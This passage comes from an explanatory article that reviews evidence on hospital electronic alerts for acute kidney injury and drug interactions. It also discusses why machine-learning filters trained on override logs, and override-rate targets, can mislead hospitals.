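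The visible alert appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's record. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis muted it for 48 hours. The software generated 226,316 alerts, including the silent ones, or about 37 per patient.

Clinicians did slightly more for patients with visible alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids within 24 hours for 38.4 percent of them, compared with 34.8 percent of the others, and recorded the diagnosis for 70 percent, compared with 63 percent. But within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients with visible alerts and 20.9 percent of the others died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, a difference that was not statistically significant.

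The results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. There, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6 percent), compared with 33 without alerts (8.6 percent), a relative risk of 1.82 (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89, and the confidence interval included 1, which means no effect.

The finding could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and there are many ways to divide six hospitals. The changes in care they measured also did not seem to explain the deaths. But a near doubling of deaths in a randomized trial is hard to dismiss, and the researchers had warned that an alert for a condition without a proven treatment could prompt unnecessary or harmful care.

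Later research on kidney alerts is somewhat more encouraging. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with fewer patients having worsening kidney injury, but not with fewer deaths. They were also associated with more patients receiving dialysis, which could mean either better detection or overtreatment.

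The Connecticut team then tested an alert that gave clinicians something specific to do. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023), Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues limited the alert to patients taking a drug that could worsen their kidney injury. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs and that outcomes improved in one subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients.

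### Do drug alerts make patients safer at all?

In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues studied five Australian hospitals that were adopting electronic records, two with interaction alerts switched on and three without. Because all five adopted electronic records, the comparison separates the effect of the alerts from that of the records. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from six months before and six months after the change.

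The researchers found 37,229 potential interactions, meaning drug pairs listed in a standard reference. They judged which were clinically relevant, given the patient's dose, illnesses and other drugs. Only 200 of the potential interactions (0.5 percent) harmed a patient. The alerts did not significantly change the rate of clinically relevant interactions or of harm.

The team appears to have published the main results only as a conference abstract, but it has reported parts of the study in more detail. *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,144 patients who received opioids. With alerts, the odds of having a potential interaction fell by 45 percent, but the odds of having a clinically relevant one did not change significantly (odds ratio 1.06, 95 percent confidence interval 0.72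 to 1.55). Doctors apparently avoided combinations that posed little danger but kept prescribing the dangerous ones, perhaps because they needed those more, for instance to treat severe pain.

The alerts may have had an effect even though the change was not significant. About 48 percent of the opioid patients had a clinically relevant interaction. If alerts reduced that share by a relative 12 percent, the size of the effect in the Dutch trial, the odds ratio would be about 0.79, which is inside the confidence interval.

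The study was even less able to detect a change in harm. Of the 1,144 opioid patients, 11 (about 1 percent) were harmed by an interaction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to half a percent, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group, and for a 12 percent relative reduction, about 100,000.

Pooled trials still leave it uncertain whether drug interaction alerts make patients safer. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed. The odds of injury from the targeted interactions were 14 percent lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44 percent lower to 34 percent higher.

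A broader review seems much more favorable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell and colleagues, 2025) covers 69 studies of alerts shown during prescribing, 58 of which (84 percent) reported better prescribing. According to the summary, patient outcomes improved in 7 of the 10 studies that measured them, although the results section lists 11 such studies. Of the other four, two found no significant effect, one found more infections after surgery, and one was the Philadelphia hard-stop trial.

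The findings differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert. Bell and colleagues found better prescribing in all 4 studies of allergy alerts, 8 of 9 on approved drug lists and 9 of 11 on laboratory results, but only 5 of 10 on drug interactions. Many of these studies tested a few alerts aimed at a known problem, whereas the Australian hospitals switched on interaction alerts in general, which is closer to what most hospitals do.

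Results also differ by study design. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies (89 percent), compared with 8 of the 13 randomized trials (62 percent). Only 12 of the non-randomized studies accounted for seasonal changes. A hospital that introduces an alert because of a known prescribing problem usually also trains its staff and watches the problem closely, so improvements in a before-and-after study may have causes other than the alert. Studies of kidney alerts show the same pattern. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports better patient outcomes in 7 of 10 non-randomized studies, while the three earlier randomized trials found less benefit and some possible harm.

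Finally, the studies used different measures of success. Clinicians can prescribe fewer risky drug combinations without measurably reducing injuries, because most of these combinations harm no one. Some of the seven favorable results for patients were indirect, such as a shorter hospital stay or fewer long QT intervals.

Overall, the evidence suggests that well-chosen alerts improve prescribing a little, but whether they prevent injuries is uncertain. There is no good evidence that switching on a full commercial set of interaction alerts makes patients safer. Even so, Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* reports that Melissa Baysari, who led the Australian study, had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave their interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts worked.

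### Filters that learn from past overrides

Baysari recommends leaving interaction alerts off unless a hospital has "some kind of smart technology" to select them. This could be a filter that uses a machine-learning model to score each alert, or a language model to read the patient's record. A language model could interpret the free-text instructions that caused the false alerts in Michigan. *AI needs patient-level data to be 'clinically useful'* (Paola, 2026) reports on a review of AI for identifying drug interactions. The review found substantial progress in the methods but described their readiness for practice as "early stage".

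A filter trained on override logs, which are convenient because hospitals already have them, predicts which alerts clinicians will dismiss, not which alerts are wrong. At Brigham and Women's, a filter that hid any type of alert with an override rate above 85 percent would have hidden every alert for the most severe interactions, although reviewers found almost none of those overrides justified.

Hiding some correct alerts can be worthwhile if clinicians then act on more correct alerts overall. Suppose a sepsis model produces 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are correct, and clinicians act on 50 of those. A filter then hides 700 alerts, including 20 correct ones. If the shorter list leads clinicians to act on 90 percent of the 80 correct alerts that remain, they will act on 72.

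But the filter can also hide drift. Suppose the hospital starts treating more patients with weak immune systems, who often have mild signs of sepsis that the filter was trained to hide. The number of correct alerts among the 700 hidden ones triples from 20 to 60. Clinicians still see 300 alerts, of which 80 are correct, so their override rate doesn't change and they have no reason to report a problem.

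A filter can also hide a rise in false alarms. In 2020, nurses' reports of extra sepsis alerts led the University of Michigan to pause the model that produced them. If a filter had removed those alerts, the nurses would have had no reason to report anything.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by recording hidden alerts and having reviewers check a random sample. In the example, detecting the rise from 20 to 60 correct alerts would require reviewing about 260 hidden alerts from each period. If the hospital instead showed clinicians a random 5 percent of the hidden alerts, it would collect only 35 a month and need more than seven months to reach that number.

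### Why a lower override rate is a poor target

A hospital can lower its override rate without improving care. Suppose clinicians override 900 of 1,000 drug safety alerts. The hospital then adds 1,000 alerts suggesting cheaper equivalent drugs, and clinicians accept half of them. The override rate falls from 90 to 70 percent, even though clinicians are interrupted twice as often and still override the same number of safety alerts.

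The override rate also doesn't show whether doctors responded to an alert in other useful ways. In Geneva, Simona and colleagues found that most patients had an ECG in the week after a doctor overrode their QT alert. If the hospital had pressed doctors to accept those alerts, some might have stopped a drug the patient needed instead of checking whether it was safe.

A higher acceptance rate can be misleading too. In Baltimore, the acceptance rate rose while the number of canceled orders fell. In the Australian opioid study, alerts seem to have led doctors to avoid interactions that mostly didn't matter.

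The Dutch trial counted the high-risk drug combinations that patients received, which is harder to improve by accident. But the Philadelphia hard stop might have done well on that measure too, so a hospital would also need to count the patients who went without a drug they needed.
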